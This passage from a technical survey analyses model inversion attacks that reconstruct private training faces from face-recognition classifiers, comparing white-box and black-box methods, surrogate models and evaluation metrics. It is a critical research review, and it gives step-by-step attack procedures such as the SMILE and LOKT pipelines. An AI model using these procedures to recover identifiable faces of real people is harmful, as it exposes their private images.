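A search can also stall once the model is confident, even if the face is still wrong. Most early white-box attacks minimised the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the target identity. The slope of this loss with respect to the target's raw score (logit) is $p - 1$, which is −0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 but only −0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so at high confidence the image hardly changes.

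PPA instead uses the Poincaré loss, a distance from hyperbolic geometry:

$$L = \operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of raw scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ is a list with 0.9999 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Distances grow very quickly as a vector's length approaches 1, so the loss keeps a useful slope after the confidence score has levelled off. Switching to this loss improved PPA by 18 points.

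Saturation is thus a problem for white-box attacks too, and black-box attackers can partly avoid it. The logarithm of the ratio between two confidence scores equals the difference between the two raw scores, which does not level off. Suppose a model can identify only two people, and the target's raw score is 5 higher than the other person's. The target's confidence score is then 0.9933. If the lead grows to 10, the confidence score rises only to 0.99995, but the logarithm of the ratio doubles. The attacker needs scores with enough decimal places to see this. RLB-MI's reward does not use the ratio. With the published settings, the reward in this example rises from −0.13 to almost 0, which is a tiny gain for an agent whose reward may have started at −144.6.

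Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of overconfident scores on PPA in *Confidently Wrong*. They divided the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, which makes the confidence scores sharper or softer without changing which person ranks first. Sharpening an ordinary model's scores cut PPA's accuracy from 90% to 56%. Softening the scores of models trained to resist inversion raised PPA's accuracy from 29% to 84%.

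They attribute this to the search reaching high confidence too early, after which the gradient nearly vanishes. But they used PPA's default loss, and in the formula above, dividing every raw score by the same number leaves $u$ unchanged. If the loss received the rescaled raw scores, the temperature could not have affected the gradient steps, only the choice of starting vectors and final images, which both rely on confidence scores. The results may therefore reflect selection more than the search.

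### Public photos that don't match

Both white-box and black-box attacks have a harder search when the generator was trained on images that poorly match the target model's training data. When Struppek and colleagues replaced FFHQ with MetFaces, a collection of painted faces, PPA's accuracy fell from 94% to 75% on a FaceScrub model and from 83% to 37% on a CelebA model. In low-resolution tests by Han and colleagues, using FFHQ instead of CelebA as public data lowered the accuracy of KED-MI, RLB-MI and BREP-MI by 31 to 36 points each. Because these losses are so similar, the mismatch explains little of the gap between white-box and black-box attacks.

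PPA handles the mismatch partly through two measures that don't require gradients. It crops the generated faces to match the framing of the private photos, and it leaves out the discriminator, which would push the images back towards the style of the public photos.

### What information theory can and cannot explain

*Query-Efficient Model Inversion Attacks*, by some of the researchers behind BMI-S, offers a more general account of why inversion is hard. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) start from Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a hidden quantity from a related signal. Let $X$ be an image, $Y$ the scores the model gives it, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of possible images. If all images are equally likely, the probability $P_e$ of guessing the wrong one satisfies

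$$P_e \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(X;Y)+1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{X}|}$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits that the scores reveal about the image.

Their example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values, so $\log_2 |\mathcal{X}|$ is 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits. They estimate the mutual information at about 1 bit. The bound is then

$$1 - \frac{2}{6272} \approx 0.99968$$

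The published value is 0.99984, which is what the formula gives without the "+1". The correction doubles the highest possible success rate, from 0.016% to 0.032%.

A bigger difficulty is that an attacker does not need the exact image. Xu and colleagues allow for this by raising the bound to the power $n$, the number of images close enough to count as a success. That step treats the close images as independent chances, although they are not independent. It also makes the bound very weak, reducing it to 0.04 when $n$ = 10,000. If each pixel may differ by a single shade of grey, $n$ can be as large as $3^{784}$, and the bound is then effectively zero, so it no longer rules out an attack that always succeeds.

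The bound also applies to a guess from a single response, while an RLB-MI attacker collects 80,000 responses and chooses each query based on earlier ones. It has no term for gradients, so two attackers who see the same scores get the same bound even if one also has the model's parameters. The bound therefore cannot explain why the attacker with the parameters does better.

For attacks with a generator, Xu and colleagues replace the space of images with the smaller latent space and include the probability that the generator can produce the private image. A smaller space is easier to search but may not contain the right face, so their attack, QE-MIA, enlarges PPA's search space. It worked best when 13 to 15 of StyleGAN2's 18 style vectors could vary separately.

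QE-MIA also uses fewer queries to rank the finished images. For each image, it computes a heat map of the regions that drove the model's decision, and it rejects the images whose maps differ most from the average. On a FaceScrub model, it needed an average of 219 queries per successful image, about a third as many as PPA. But QE-MIA is a white-box attack, and its queries can include a backward pass, so this figure doesn't show how many queries a black-box attacker would need.

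### Did the gap close in 2023?

PPA had been public for more than a year when RLB-MI appeared, but Han and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Struppek and colleagues had already tested KED-MI, the white-box attack that RLB-MI beat, at higher resolution, on a FaceScrub model with FFHQ as public data:

| White-box attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPA | 88.46% |
| VMI | 61.63% |
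| GMI | 13.11% |
| KED-MI | 5.72% |

KED-MI was built for small images, and Struppek and colleagues suspect that its simple GAN was partly to blame. VMI is a better comparison because it used the same StyleGAN2 as PPA and had the same access, yet it still finished 27 points behind.

Han and colleagues showed that RLB-MI, an attack without gradients, can beat one white-box attack, KED-MI, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Without the margin term in its loss, RLB-MI would have lost to KED-MI on Face.evoLVe, and a white-box attacker could use a margin term too. The two attacks also used different generators and different objectives, so the comparison doesn't support the 2025 claim by Shumaker and colleagues that black-box attacks with GANs can outperform equivalent white-box ones.

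### The 2025 retest

Li and colleagues attacked six face recognisers that they had downloaded, and targeted the first 49 people in each. For each set of private photos they had two recognisers, and each one judged the attacks on the other. With generators trained on CelebA, the attack accuracies were:

| Target model | People | PPA | MIRROR, white-box | RLB-MI | MIRROR, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
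| VGGFace, VGG16 | 2,622 | 98.0% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| VGGFace, VGG16BN | 2,622 | 100% | 77.6% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| VGGFace2, ResNet50 | 8,631 | 100% | 63.3% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| VGGFace2, InceptionV1 | 8,631 | 93.9% | 51.0% | 40.8% | 26.5% |
| CASIA, InceptionV1 | 10,575 | 77.6% | 57.1% | 16.3% | 28.6% |
| CASIA, SphereFace | 10,575 | 57.1% | 61.2% | 0% | 16.3% |

Each person accounts for about 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Both white-box attacks beat both black-box attacks on every model. The black-box attacks did worst on the models with the most people. This is what one would expect if poor starting points hold them back, but those models also differ in their training photos.

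The two versions of MIRROR give the cleanest estimate of how much access to gradients helps. Both use the same type of generator, the same clipping and the same number of calls to the target model. The white-box version, which uses gradients, was 39 points ahead on ResNet50 and 20 to 45 points ahead across the six models. The black-box version uses one particular genetic algorithm, and a better search might have narrowed the gap.

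PPA beat white-box MIRROR by 37 points on ResNet50, although both had gradients and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, both build on StyleGAN generators. About half of the 76-point gap between PPA and black-box MIRROR on this model therefore comes from better attack design, and the other half from white-box access.

In some set-ups, a black-box attack can even score higher than its white-box version. In *MIBench*'s tests, black-box MIRROR reached 86% when searching style vectors, compared with 65% for white-box MIRROR, and 88% compared with 46% when searching $z$. With style vectors, however, the black-box images were no closer to the private photos than the white-box images were, and the genetic algorithm left visible artefacts in the black-box images.

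**The generator.** RLB-MI's 57-point deficit to PPA on ResNet50 is harder to break down by cause, because RLB-MI has no white-box version to compare it with. Li and colleagues kept each attack's default type of generator, so RLB-MI used a simpler GAN than PPA did. That alone could account for much of the deficit, since PPA did much worse with BigGAN, and CG-MI lost 45 points on CelebA with DCGAN instead of StyleGAN2.

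RLB-MI may trail by more than 57 points. Li and colleagues consider its scores inflated because the evaluation model accepted some badly distorted images with high confidence. With an FFHQ generator, RLB-MI scored 63% on ResNet50 and black-box MIRROR scored 45%, but RLB-MI's images were on average further from the target people's photos in the evaluation model's feature space.

Replacing CelebA with FFHQ as the source of public photos raised the scores of both black-box attacks on ResNet50 by 20 points and that of white-box MIRROR by 18. PPA, which had no room to improve, recovered one fewer person. Better public photos therefore brought the black-box attacks closer to PPA but left their gap to white-box MIRROR almost unchanged.

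The gap between black-box and white-box attacks can be small when the black-box attack uses a modern generator and a good loss. CG-MI scored only 7 to 17 points below PPA, depending on the dataset and the loss. However, the gap was smallest on FaceScrub, which has only 530 people, so a usable starting face is much easier to find there than among 8,631 people.

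## Can a local copy of the model replace most of the queries?

An attacker can use some of the queries to build a local copy of the target model instead of using them all for search. The attacker submits a batch of images, records the target model's answers and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. Because the surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can compute gradients through it and run a white-box attack on it without querying the target model. If the copy is good enough, the resulting face also scores well on the target model, and a short final search on the target model can improve it.

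The simplest copy, a surrogate trained on public photos labelled by the target model, works badly. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) tested one trained on public photos from CelebA. KED-MI had an attack accuracy of 5.9% when run on the surrogate, compared with 81.1% when run on the target model itself. This is largely because of the uneven coverage described above, since the surrogate learns little about people to whom the target model assigns almost no faces. Balancing the training set with altered copies of the rarer faces raised attack accuracy only to 9.6%.

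### SMILE: a copy from 2,500 queries

Li and colleagues designed their attack, SMILE, around this problem. It needs confidence scores and works as follows:

1. Generate 2,500 random faces with a StyleGAN, submit them to the target model and store all the scores.
2. Take a face recogniser that somebody else trained on different photos. Freeze all of it except the last layer of its feature extractor and the classifier that follows.
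3. Make three copies of that last layer and give each a new classifier with one output for every person in the target model. The surrogate's answer is the average of the three.
4. Train these parts on the 2,500 stored answers.
5. Run the white-box version of MIRROR on the surrogate to get a style vector for the target identity.
6. Starting from that vector, run a gradient-free search on the target model.

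The attacker does steps 1 to 4 once per target model and repeats only the last two for each person.

Freezing layers matters because 2,500 images are too few to retrain a whole network. When Li and colleagues retrained every layer of a basic surrogate, its accuracy on private photos fell from 2.6% to 0.4%.

The main part of the training loss makes each classifier match the target model's full list of scores, so the surrogate learns something even about people who are never the target's top prediction. A smaller part rewards the classifiers for getting the top label right. A third part penalises the three classifiers for agreeing too closely, so that they make different mistakes and their average is better than any one of them.

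The last ingredient gives more weight to images of rarely seen people. Counting only first places would be a poor measure of rarity, since nearly nine people in ten have none. Li and colleagues therefore count how often each person $c$ appears among the ten highest scores of any image. That makes 25,000 places for 8,631 people, or about three each. If the count is $n_c$, an image whose top label is $c$ gets the weight

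$$W_c = \frac{1-0.9}{1-0.9^{\,n_c+1}}$$

A person who appears once gets a weight of 0.53, one who appears ten times gets 0.15, and one who appears a hundred times gets 0.10. The rarest faces therefore count about five times as much as the most common ones.

Each addition made the surrogate more accurate on the private photos. These figures are for an InceptionV1 surrogate and two target models trained on VGGFace2:

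| Training method | ResNet50, CelebA generator | ResNet50, FFHQ generator | InceptionV1, CelebA generator | InceptionV1, FFHQ generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, scores only | 2.6% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Three differing classifiers | 5.3% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 25.4% |
| Top label added | 6.2% | 14.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| Reweighting added | 8.9% | 20.5% | 21.8% | 36.5% |

The number of classifiers hardly affected accuracy. With the CelebA generator and the ResNet50 target, accuracy stayed between 8% and 10% with 3 to 50 classifiers.

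Even the best of these surrogates is a poor copy, since the target models score 94% and 97% on such photos. But random guessing among 8,631 people would be right about 0.01% of the time, so the surrogate still learned a good deal from 2,500 answers.

Real photos of the private people would not have helped much at this budget. Li and colleagues trained the surrogate on the ResNet50 model's scores for 2,500 private photos, and it reached 8.2%, less than with either set of generated faces. They suggest that the target model is very confident about photos it was trained on, so its scores reveal little beyond the identity of one person. For a generated face, the target spreads its confidence over several people, and the surrogate learns how each of them compares with the face. With 10,000 images, the surrogate did slightly better with private photos than with the FFHQ faces, at 33.2% against 32.3%.

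### Why the final search needs a good start

For the last step, SMILE uses NGOpt, a tool in the optimisation library Nevergrad that picks an algorithm from basic facts such as the number of coordinates and the query budget. For 512 coordinates and a budget of 2,500 queries, it chose an algorithm called MetaModelOnePlusOne. (Li and colleagues' table of query costs lists only 1,000 queries for this step.)

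"OnePlusOne" refers to one parent and one child. The algorithm keeps a single vector, the parent, and adds random noise to it to create the child. It then queries the target model with the child, which replaces the parent only if it scores better. The next random step is larger after a success and smaller after a failure.

The "meta-model" is a simple formula, typically quadratic, that the algorithm fits to past scores to guess where the best point lies. In 512 dimensions, a few thousand scores are far too few to determine a full quadratic, so the search probably amounts to only the one-parent, one-child procedure.

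That procedure uses few resources but progresses slowly. Even on the easiest landscape, a perfectly round bowl with $n$ coordinates, each query reduces the distance to the bottom by a fraction of at most about $0.2/n$. At that rate, with 512 coordinates, 1,000 queries would remove about a third of the distance and 2,500 about 60%. A real target model's scores are much less regular. The algorithm also has no population of candidates, so if it starts near the wrong optimum, it usually stays there. MIRROR's genetic search compares many candidates at once, so it depends less on any single starting point.

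Li and colleagues plotted the search once from the best face in the initial pool and once from the surrogate's face. The search from the surrogate's face approached the target in a few steps and avoided the poor solutions where it can get stuck. They did not report attack accuracy for the same search without the surrogate, so it is hard to say how many of SMILE's successes depend on the surrogate.

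For this step, they widened MIRROR's clipping limit from 1 to 1.7 standard deviations so the search could reach more distinctive faces. Only about 9% of the coordinates of an ordinary random vector lie outside the wider limit.

### Does SMILE beat RLB-MI?

Li and colleagues tested SMILE on the same 49 people per model as the other attacks, using two to six different surrogates for each target. The table gives the worst and best surrogate, with the spread over three runs:

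| Target model | RLB-MI, CelebA generator | SMILE, CelebA generator | RLB-MI, FFHQ generator | SMILE, FFHQ generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, VGG16 | 71.4% | 70.1 ± 1.9 to 72.1 ± 1.9 | 67.3% | 72.8 ± 2.5 to 81.0 ± 1.9 |
| VGGFace, VGG16BN | 71.4% | 63.3 ± 1.7 to 72.1 ± 1.0 | 61.2% | 56.5 ± 2.5 to 75.4 ± 3.2 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet50 | 42.9% | 39.5 ± 1.0 to 44.2 ± 2.5 | 63.3% | 68.7 ± 1.9 to 74.1 ± 2.5 |
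| VGGFace2, InceptionV1 | 40.8% | 41.5 ± 1.0 to 50.3 ± 1.0 | 71.4% | 79.6 ± 1.7 to 89.8 ± 1.7 |
| CASIA, InceptionV1 | 16.3% | 37.7 ± 0.9 to 47.6 ± 1.0 | 53.1% | 49.4 ± 5.5 to 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CASIA, SphereFace | 0% | 39.5 ± 1.9 to 51.7 ± 1.9 | 16.3% | 38.4 ± 4.5 to 58.5 ± 5.9 |

With the CelebA generator, SMILE clearly beats RLB-MI on the two CASIA models and roughly ties with it on the two VGGFace models and on ResNet50. On ResNet50, SMILE's better surrogate recovered an average of 21.7 of the 49 people (44%), against 21 for RLB-MI. The spread over runs understates the uncertainty, because all three runs attacked the same people. With only 49 people, a score of 44% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Still, a tie is a good result for SMILE, because it uses about a twentieth of the queries and adversarial examples probably inflate RLB-MI's scores.

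SMILE does better with the more varied FFHQ generator. With the best surrogate, it beats RLB-MI on all six models, by 11 to 42 points. But an attacker has no private photos to test the surrogates with, so they can't tell which one is best. With the worst surrogate, SMILE falls behind RLB-MI on two of the six models.

A more accurate surrogate doesn't reliably make the attack more successful either. Li and colleagues used both InceptionV1 and EfficientNetB0 surrogates against the two VGGFace2 models. InceptionV1 was at least twice as accurate on private photos in all four combinations of target and generator, yet EfficientNetB0 gave the more successful attack in two of them. The attack needs useful gradients on generated faces of one person, which accuracy on real, private photos of everyone doesn't measure.

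Higher attack accuracy did not always mean that the reconstructed faces were closer to the target people's photos. Against the CASIA InceptionV1 model, with the CelebA generator, a MobileNetV2 surrogate gave the highest accuracy, 47.6%, but its images were on average 561 units from those photos in the evaluation model's feature space, slightly further than RLB-MI's 556. The ResNet50 surrogate had the lowest accuracy but a distance of 420.

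### LOKT: a surrogate from labels alone

SMILE trains on full score vectors. LOKT, the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, receives only the top label, so each answer from a model that recognizes 1,000 people provides at most about 10 bits of information. To make up for this, LOKT uses far more queries and a generator that learns to produce images of the people missing from the attacker's data.

The generator $G$ takes a random vector $z$ and a requested identity $y$. A second network judges whether an image looks real and also contains a classifier $C$, which tries to name the person. For each generated image $x = G(z,y)$, the target model $T$ supplies a label, $T(x)$. Leaving out the terms for realism, the two losses are

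$$\text{classifier: } -\ln C_{T(x)}(x), \qquad \text{generator: } -\ln C_y(x)$$

Suppose the attacker asks the generator for an image of person 12 and the target model labels the result "person 40". The classifier learns to label this image as person 40. The generator then uses the classifier's gradient to make its next attempt look more like person 12. At first the requested and returned labels almost never match, but they match more often as training continues, so the training data become more balanced. Public photos serve only to teach the networks what real faces look like.

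After training, the attacker can use the classifier as the surrogate. Alternatively, they can generate a new set of labelled faces, about 500 for each person, and train one or more separate networks on it. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results from an ensemble of three DenseNets. They attacked it with PLG-MI, a white-box method that searches a generator conditioned on identity, and used LOKT's own generator for this. The target in these tests was a FaceNet64 model:

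| Private data | Public data | BREP-MI | LOKT, ensemble | PLG-MI on the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 73.9% ± 5.0 | 93.9% ± 2.8 | 99.0% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.2% ± 6.6 | 58.6% ± 4.9 | 92.5% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 55.6% ± 4.3 | 80.0% ± 3.2 | 99.6% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.0% ± 5.1 | 62.1% ± 3.9 | 95.0% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.3% ± 4.0 | 53.7% ± 4.6 | 89.1% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 72.8% ± 3.9 | 94.4% ± 3.9 | 100% |

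LOKT beats BREP-MI by 16 to 24 points in every row. On CelebA with matching public photos, it also comes within about 5 points of a white-box attack, despite seeing only labels. The gap with the white-box attack grows to 33 points when the public photos come from FFHQ, and is about as large on FaceScrub with either source of public photos. The surrogate evidently substitutes for the target model much better in some set-ups than in others.

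Part of LOKT's lead comes from PLG-MI rather than from the surrogate. With KED-MI as the white-box attack, the same ensemble reached 69.0% on CelebA, below BREP-MI's 73.9%. The choice of surrogate also matters. Nguyen and colleagues tried a method designed to steal a model's general behaviour from its labels. Using PLG-MI on a DenseNet copy made this way, they got an attack accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 92.8% for LOKT's DenseNet.

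A surrogate trained on labels can guide a search for high confidence, even though the labels don't include confidence scores. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the order in which networks learn. A network first learns the patterns that many images of a person share and fits unusual images later, so the surrogate and the target model are both most confident about typical faces. In their tests, faces that scored above 0.9 on the surrogate usually scored high on the target as well.

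LOKT used about 12 million queries on its 1,000-person target before the first attack. Models that cover more people could be harder, because the target model must label at least some faces as a given person before the classifier can learn anything about them. Li and colleagues considered this unworkable for thousands of people and tried attacking only those who had received the most labels. With 2,500 labels, a SMILE surrogate and no final search, they recovered 16% to 39% of those people. That would suit only an attacker who doesn't mind whose face they recover.

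LOKT also works on images other than faces. In tests by Liu and Zhu, it did about equally well on a face model and a palmprint model, while BREP-MI recovered 52% of identities from the face model but only 20% from the palmprint model. They also found that storing a model's weights and activations as 8-bit integers can leave a white-box attacker with no usable gradient. LOKT avoids this problem because its gradients come from the surrogate.

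### TMI: from scores straight to a face

In *Targeted Model Inversion*, Jeong, Chung and colleagues (2024) instead study an attacker who has intercepted the scores for a photo that somebody else submitted and wants to reconstruct that photo, including details such as glasses and expression. Their attack, TMI, can also target an identity if the attacker makes up a score vector that favours it.

The attacker generates 100,000 faces with StyleGAN2, queries the target model with each, and stores the style vector, the image and the target's scores. They train two networks on this data. One replaces StyleGAN2's mapping network and predicts the style vector from the scores. Many different faces can get similar scores, and the training minimises squared error, so this network tends to predict the average of their style vectors. The other is a surrogate that predicts the scores from the image. It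 starts as StyleGAN2's discriminator, already trained on many faces, with its last layer replaced.

The attacker needs no further queries to reconstruct a photo. They feed the photo's scores to the new mapping network and improve the resulting style vector with 5,000 gradient steps through the surrogate. Every 500 steps, TMI resets a random 5% of the vector to its starting value, which helps the search escape poor solutions.

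On a FaceScrub model, TMI identified the right person in 34.1% of 1,000 test photos. (Another table in the paper gives 38.0% for what appears to be the same test, perhaps because of swapped digits.) BREP-MI got 26.1%, RLB-MI 25.7% and black-box MIRROR 20.3%, while the white-box attacks PPA and MIRROR got 78% and 81%. TMI had better coverage of the real photos, at 20.7%, compared with 14.4% for PPA and 6.1% for black-box MIRROR. That comparison favours TMI because the other attacks search for a typical face and don't use the scores for the particular photo.

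The surrogate is the weak part of TMI. When Jeong and colleagues replaced it with the target model, the results improved by 64% on average and were better than those of the white-box attacks. A surrogate trained from scratch did much worse than one built from the discriminator and often failed to reproduce even the identity. SMILE and TMI thus both benefit from starting with a network already trained on faces.

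### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. *Unstoppable Attack* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains one without a surrogate classifier. The target model labels each public photo, and the diffusion model learns to remove noise from the photo given that label. In the paper's example, a classifier for the digits 0 to 4 tends to label a 7 or a 9 as "1", so the attacker can learn something about the private 1s from public 7s and 9s.

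To produce a face, the model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the target label $l$ and once without a label, and combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+\omega)\,\varepsilon(x,l) - \omega\,\varepsilon(x)$$

The guidance strength $\omega$, set to 4 in the experiments, amplifies the label's effect on the generated face. A higher value makes the face more typical of the label but less realistic. The attacker then generates many faces, crops and flips each one at random, and keeps those that the target model still labels correctly most often.

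Labelling the full set of public photos from CelebA takes about 200,000 queries, and the same labels can be used for every identity. But the photos cover some identities better than others, so the method's results are uneven too. For one person whom the target model never recognised in test photos, the best generated face kept the right label in only 38% of the random alterations.

More recent attacks with diffusion models mostly start from other information. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), the attacker already has a leaked embedding, the list of features that a recognition system stores for an enrolled person. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes a similar attack on embeddings that a system has tried to protect. An embedding describes one face in detail, so these attackers don't need to find the right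 person from a class number.

Diffusion models might also supply better images for training a surrogate. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports using 5,000 label queries to copy a classifier of ten kinds of everyday object. The copy reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for an earlier method. But ten broad classes are much easier to cover than thousands of faces. The paper also tested how well the copy classified images, and SMILE's results show that this is an unreliable guide to inversion.

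### A surrogate or a critic?

RLB-MI's critic is also a differentiable substitute for the target model's answers. It differs from a surrogate in what it has to learn and how much of each answer it uses.

A surrogate takes an image as input and only has to learn to imitate the target model, because the attacker can already compute gradients through the generator. The critic takes the latent vector as input, so it must learn the combined effect of the generator and the target model, and it starts from random weights. SMILE's surrogate starts as a trained face recogniser and learns from all 8,631 scores in each answer, whereas the critic learns from a single reward that depends on at most two of the scores.

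The critic has an advantage because it keeps learning during the search, so new answers correct its mistakes. SMILE trains its surrogate on random faces and doesn't update it with answers from the final search. TMI also keeps its surrogate fixed. LOKT is closer to the critic because the target model labels new faces throughout training as the generator improves.

An attack could combine the two by retraining the surrogate on the target model's answers to the best faces the search finds. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) similarly alternates between training a surrogate and attacking it, but its goal is to find adversarial examples. An inversion attack would also have to keep its search from drifting towards such examples.

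The methods differ most in what they can reuse for the next person:

| Attack | What the local network predicts | What the next identity can reuse | New queries for each identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI | reward from a latent vector | nothing | the whole search |
| SMILE | all scores from an image | first 2,500 answers and the surrogate | the final search |
| LOKT | label from an image | generator and surrogates | none |
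| TMI | scores from an image, and style vector from scores | both networks | none |
| Diffusion attack of Liu and Wang | noise in an image, given a label | the diffusion model | only to rank finished faces |

RLB-MI reuses its queries poorly, partly because of its design. Its 40,000 episodes produce score vectors that cover every identity, and an attacker could save them to train a surrogate for the next target. The faces queried would be less varied than SMILE's random ones because the agent's search concentrates on one person, but the first few thousand, generated before the search narrows, might work nearly as well.

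## What does attack accuracy measure?

Most of the comparisons so far use attack accuracy, so which reconstructions count as successes depends on the evaluation classifier, the second network trained on the private photos. Researchers have measured attacks this way since the GMI experiments of 2020, normally with an evaluation classifier whose architecture differs from the target model's.

### Why the target model cannot judge its own inversions

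The search pushes up the target model's score until the model gives the right answer, so the model's agreement shows only that the search worked. Liu and Zhu recorded how many identities each classifier recognised when they attacked a palmprint model and an iris model, both stored at about four bits per number:

| Attack | Identities | Target model agrees | Evaluation classifier agrees | Both agree |
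|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI, palmprints | 50 | 47 | 10 | 10 |
| RLB-MI, palmprints | 50 | 32 | 14 | 14 |
| BREP-MI, irises | 150 | 146 | 92 | 92 |
| RLB-MI, irises | 150 | 150 | 128 | 128 |
| LOKT, irises | 150 | 39 | 15 | 7 |

If the target model were the judge, BREP-MI would score 94% on palmprints. The evaluation classifier gives it 20%.

The last column is what Liu and Zhu call strict success. Bao and colleagues used the same rule for DBB-MI so that fewer noisy images would count as the target person. In the table, the rule doesn't change the results for BREP-MI or RLB-MI, because both attacks search on the target model itself, and it had already accepted every image that the evaluation classifier accepted. The rule lowers the result for LOKT, which searches on a surrogate. The evaluation classifier accepted eight of LOKT's irises that the target model rejected. If the evaluation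 classifier was right about those eight, strict success undercounts the leak.

Attack accuracy also depends on which classifier evaluates the images. When Liu and Zhu re-evaluated the images from one of their iris models with a different network, the success rates changed, and so did some of the trends across versions of the model.

### What the other measures add

Under top-5 accuracy, an attack succeeds if the target identity is among the evaluation classifier's five highest scores, so near misses count. Li and colleagues tested RLB-MI on the ResNet50 model that covers 8,631 people and measured 43% accuracy and 65% top-5 accuracy. With only 50 people to choose from, a random guess would be in the top five one time in ten.

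Two other measures are distances in the evaluation classifier's feature space, where each image is represented by the numbers the classifier computes just before its final scores. One measures the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest real photo of the target person, and the other measures the distance to the class centre, the average of the features of that person's photos. The centre can be closer than any photo. If two photos have the features (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the reconstruction has (1, 0), it lies 1.41 from each photo but only 1 from their centre. Both distances show how close a reconstruction is, whereas accuracy only counts it as a success or failure. But they come from the same network as the accuracy figure, so an image that the classifier wrongly labels as the target person may also have features close to those of the real photos. The scale of the distances also differs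 between networks.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. It summarises the features of each set by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and computes

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A low FID means that the reconstructions, taken together, look like the real photos, but FID does not measure whether each image shows the right person. In Liu and Zhu's palmprint test, LOKT had the best FID, at 168, against 328 for RLB-MI and 373 for BREP-MI. But the evaluation classifier recognised 3 of LOKT's 50 palms, compared with 14 for RLB-MI and 10 for BREP-MI.

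The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference, it equals

$$10\,\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

Bao and colleagues report a PSNR of 20.66 for DBB-MI on VGG16, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9% of the full brightness range. PSNR suits an attack that tries to recover a particular photo, but it is a poor measure of likeness, because a perfect portrait with the head turned the other way would score badly. On FaceScrub, BREP-MI had a higher PSNR than RLB-MI (20.8 against 19.2) but a lower accuracy (30.5% against 42.0%).

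None of these measures shows how many of the private photos an attack has recovered. Suppose one attack produces a close match to each of a person's five photos, and another produces five close matches to the same photo. The two attacks could have the same accuracy and average distance, but coverage, the share of real photos with a reconstruction close by, would be higher for the first attack.

Li, Bai and colleagues combine coverage and distance in one score. They assign each reconstruction to its nearest private photo. Photo $i$ then contributes $1/(d_i + c)$, where $d_i$ is the smallest distance recorded for that photo and $c$ is a constant that keeps the fraction from becoming extremely large when $d_i$ is close to zero. A photo with no reconstruction assigned contributes zero, and the score is the average over all photos. With $c = 1$ and every match at a distance of 1, the first attack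 scores 0.5 and the second 0.1. Submitting the same images twice doesn't change this score, whereas duplicates can shift the FID.

This score measures how exposed each photo is, so an owner can also use it to find the photos most at risk. But it still relies on distances between features, and it assigns every reconstruction to some photo, even when the match is poor.

### Images that fool both classifiers

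An image could also fool both the target model and the evaluation classifier without resembling the person. Both networks learned the same task from the same photos, so they may make the same mistakes. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens.

They call such images false positives and point out that they fit the definition of a "Type I" adversarial example. The more familiar kind of adversarial example is a photo with changes that are too small to see but make a classifier give a different answer. In a Type I example, the image changes so much that a person would no longer recognise the subject, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Adversarial examples made for one network are often transferable, meaning they also work on other networks trained for the same task.

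Ho and colleagues also ran an experiment, because matching a definition doesn't show how the images came about. They collected reconstructions that did not resemble the target person and ran evaluation classifiers on them. For PPA on FaceScrub, one evaluation classifier still classified 89% of them as the target person, and another 74%. As a control, they assigned a random FaceScrub identity to each of a set of photos of strangers from FFHQ. The two classifiers predicted that identity less than 1% of the time.

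That is a weak control, because FaceScrub has 530 people and a stranger's photo would match a random name only about 0.2% of the time by chance. A reconstruction with the right jaw and eyebrows but the wrong face overall would match far more often, even without any adversarial pattern. Photos of lookalikes would have made a harder test. The experiment does show that the evaluation classifier accepts many poor likenesses, but not how many of them are adversarial and how many are partial likenesses.

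Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal language model (one that accepts images as well as text), to judge whether reconstructions resembled the target person. In each query, they showed it a reconstruction beside four real photos of the target and asked whether they showed the same individual. They instructed it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Gemini was trained on broad data for general purposes, so an image tuned to fool a 530-way face classifier is less likely to fool Gemini too. Judging nearly 72,000 images cost about 21 dollars.

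The test covered 27 white-box attacks, 23 on models without defences and four on models with them. In the 23 without defences, the evaluation classifier accepted between 41% and 99% of the images that Gemini had rejected. The figure was 61% for dog breeds, so the problem also occurs outside faces. An additional test covered the label-only attack BREP-MI.

### From a false positive rate to a corrected accuracy

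The false positive rate is the share of bad likenesses that the evaluation classifier accepts. A rate of 99% does not mean that 99% of the reported successes are false, because the share of successes that are false also depends on how many bad likenesses there are.

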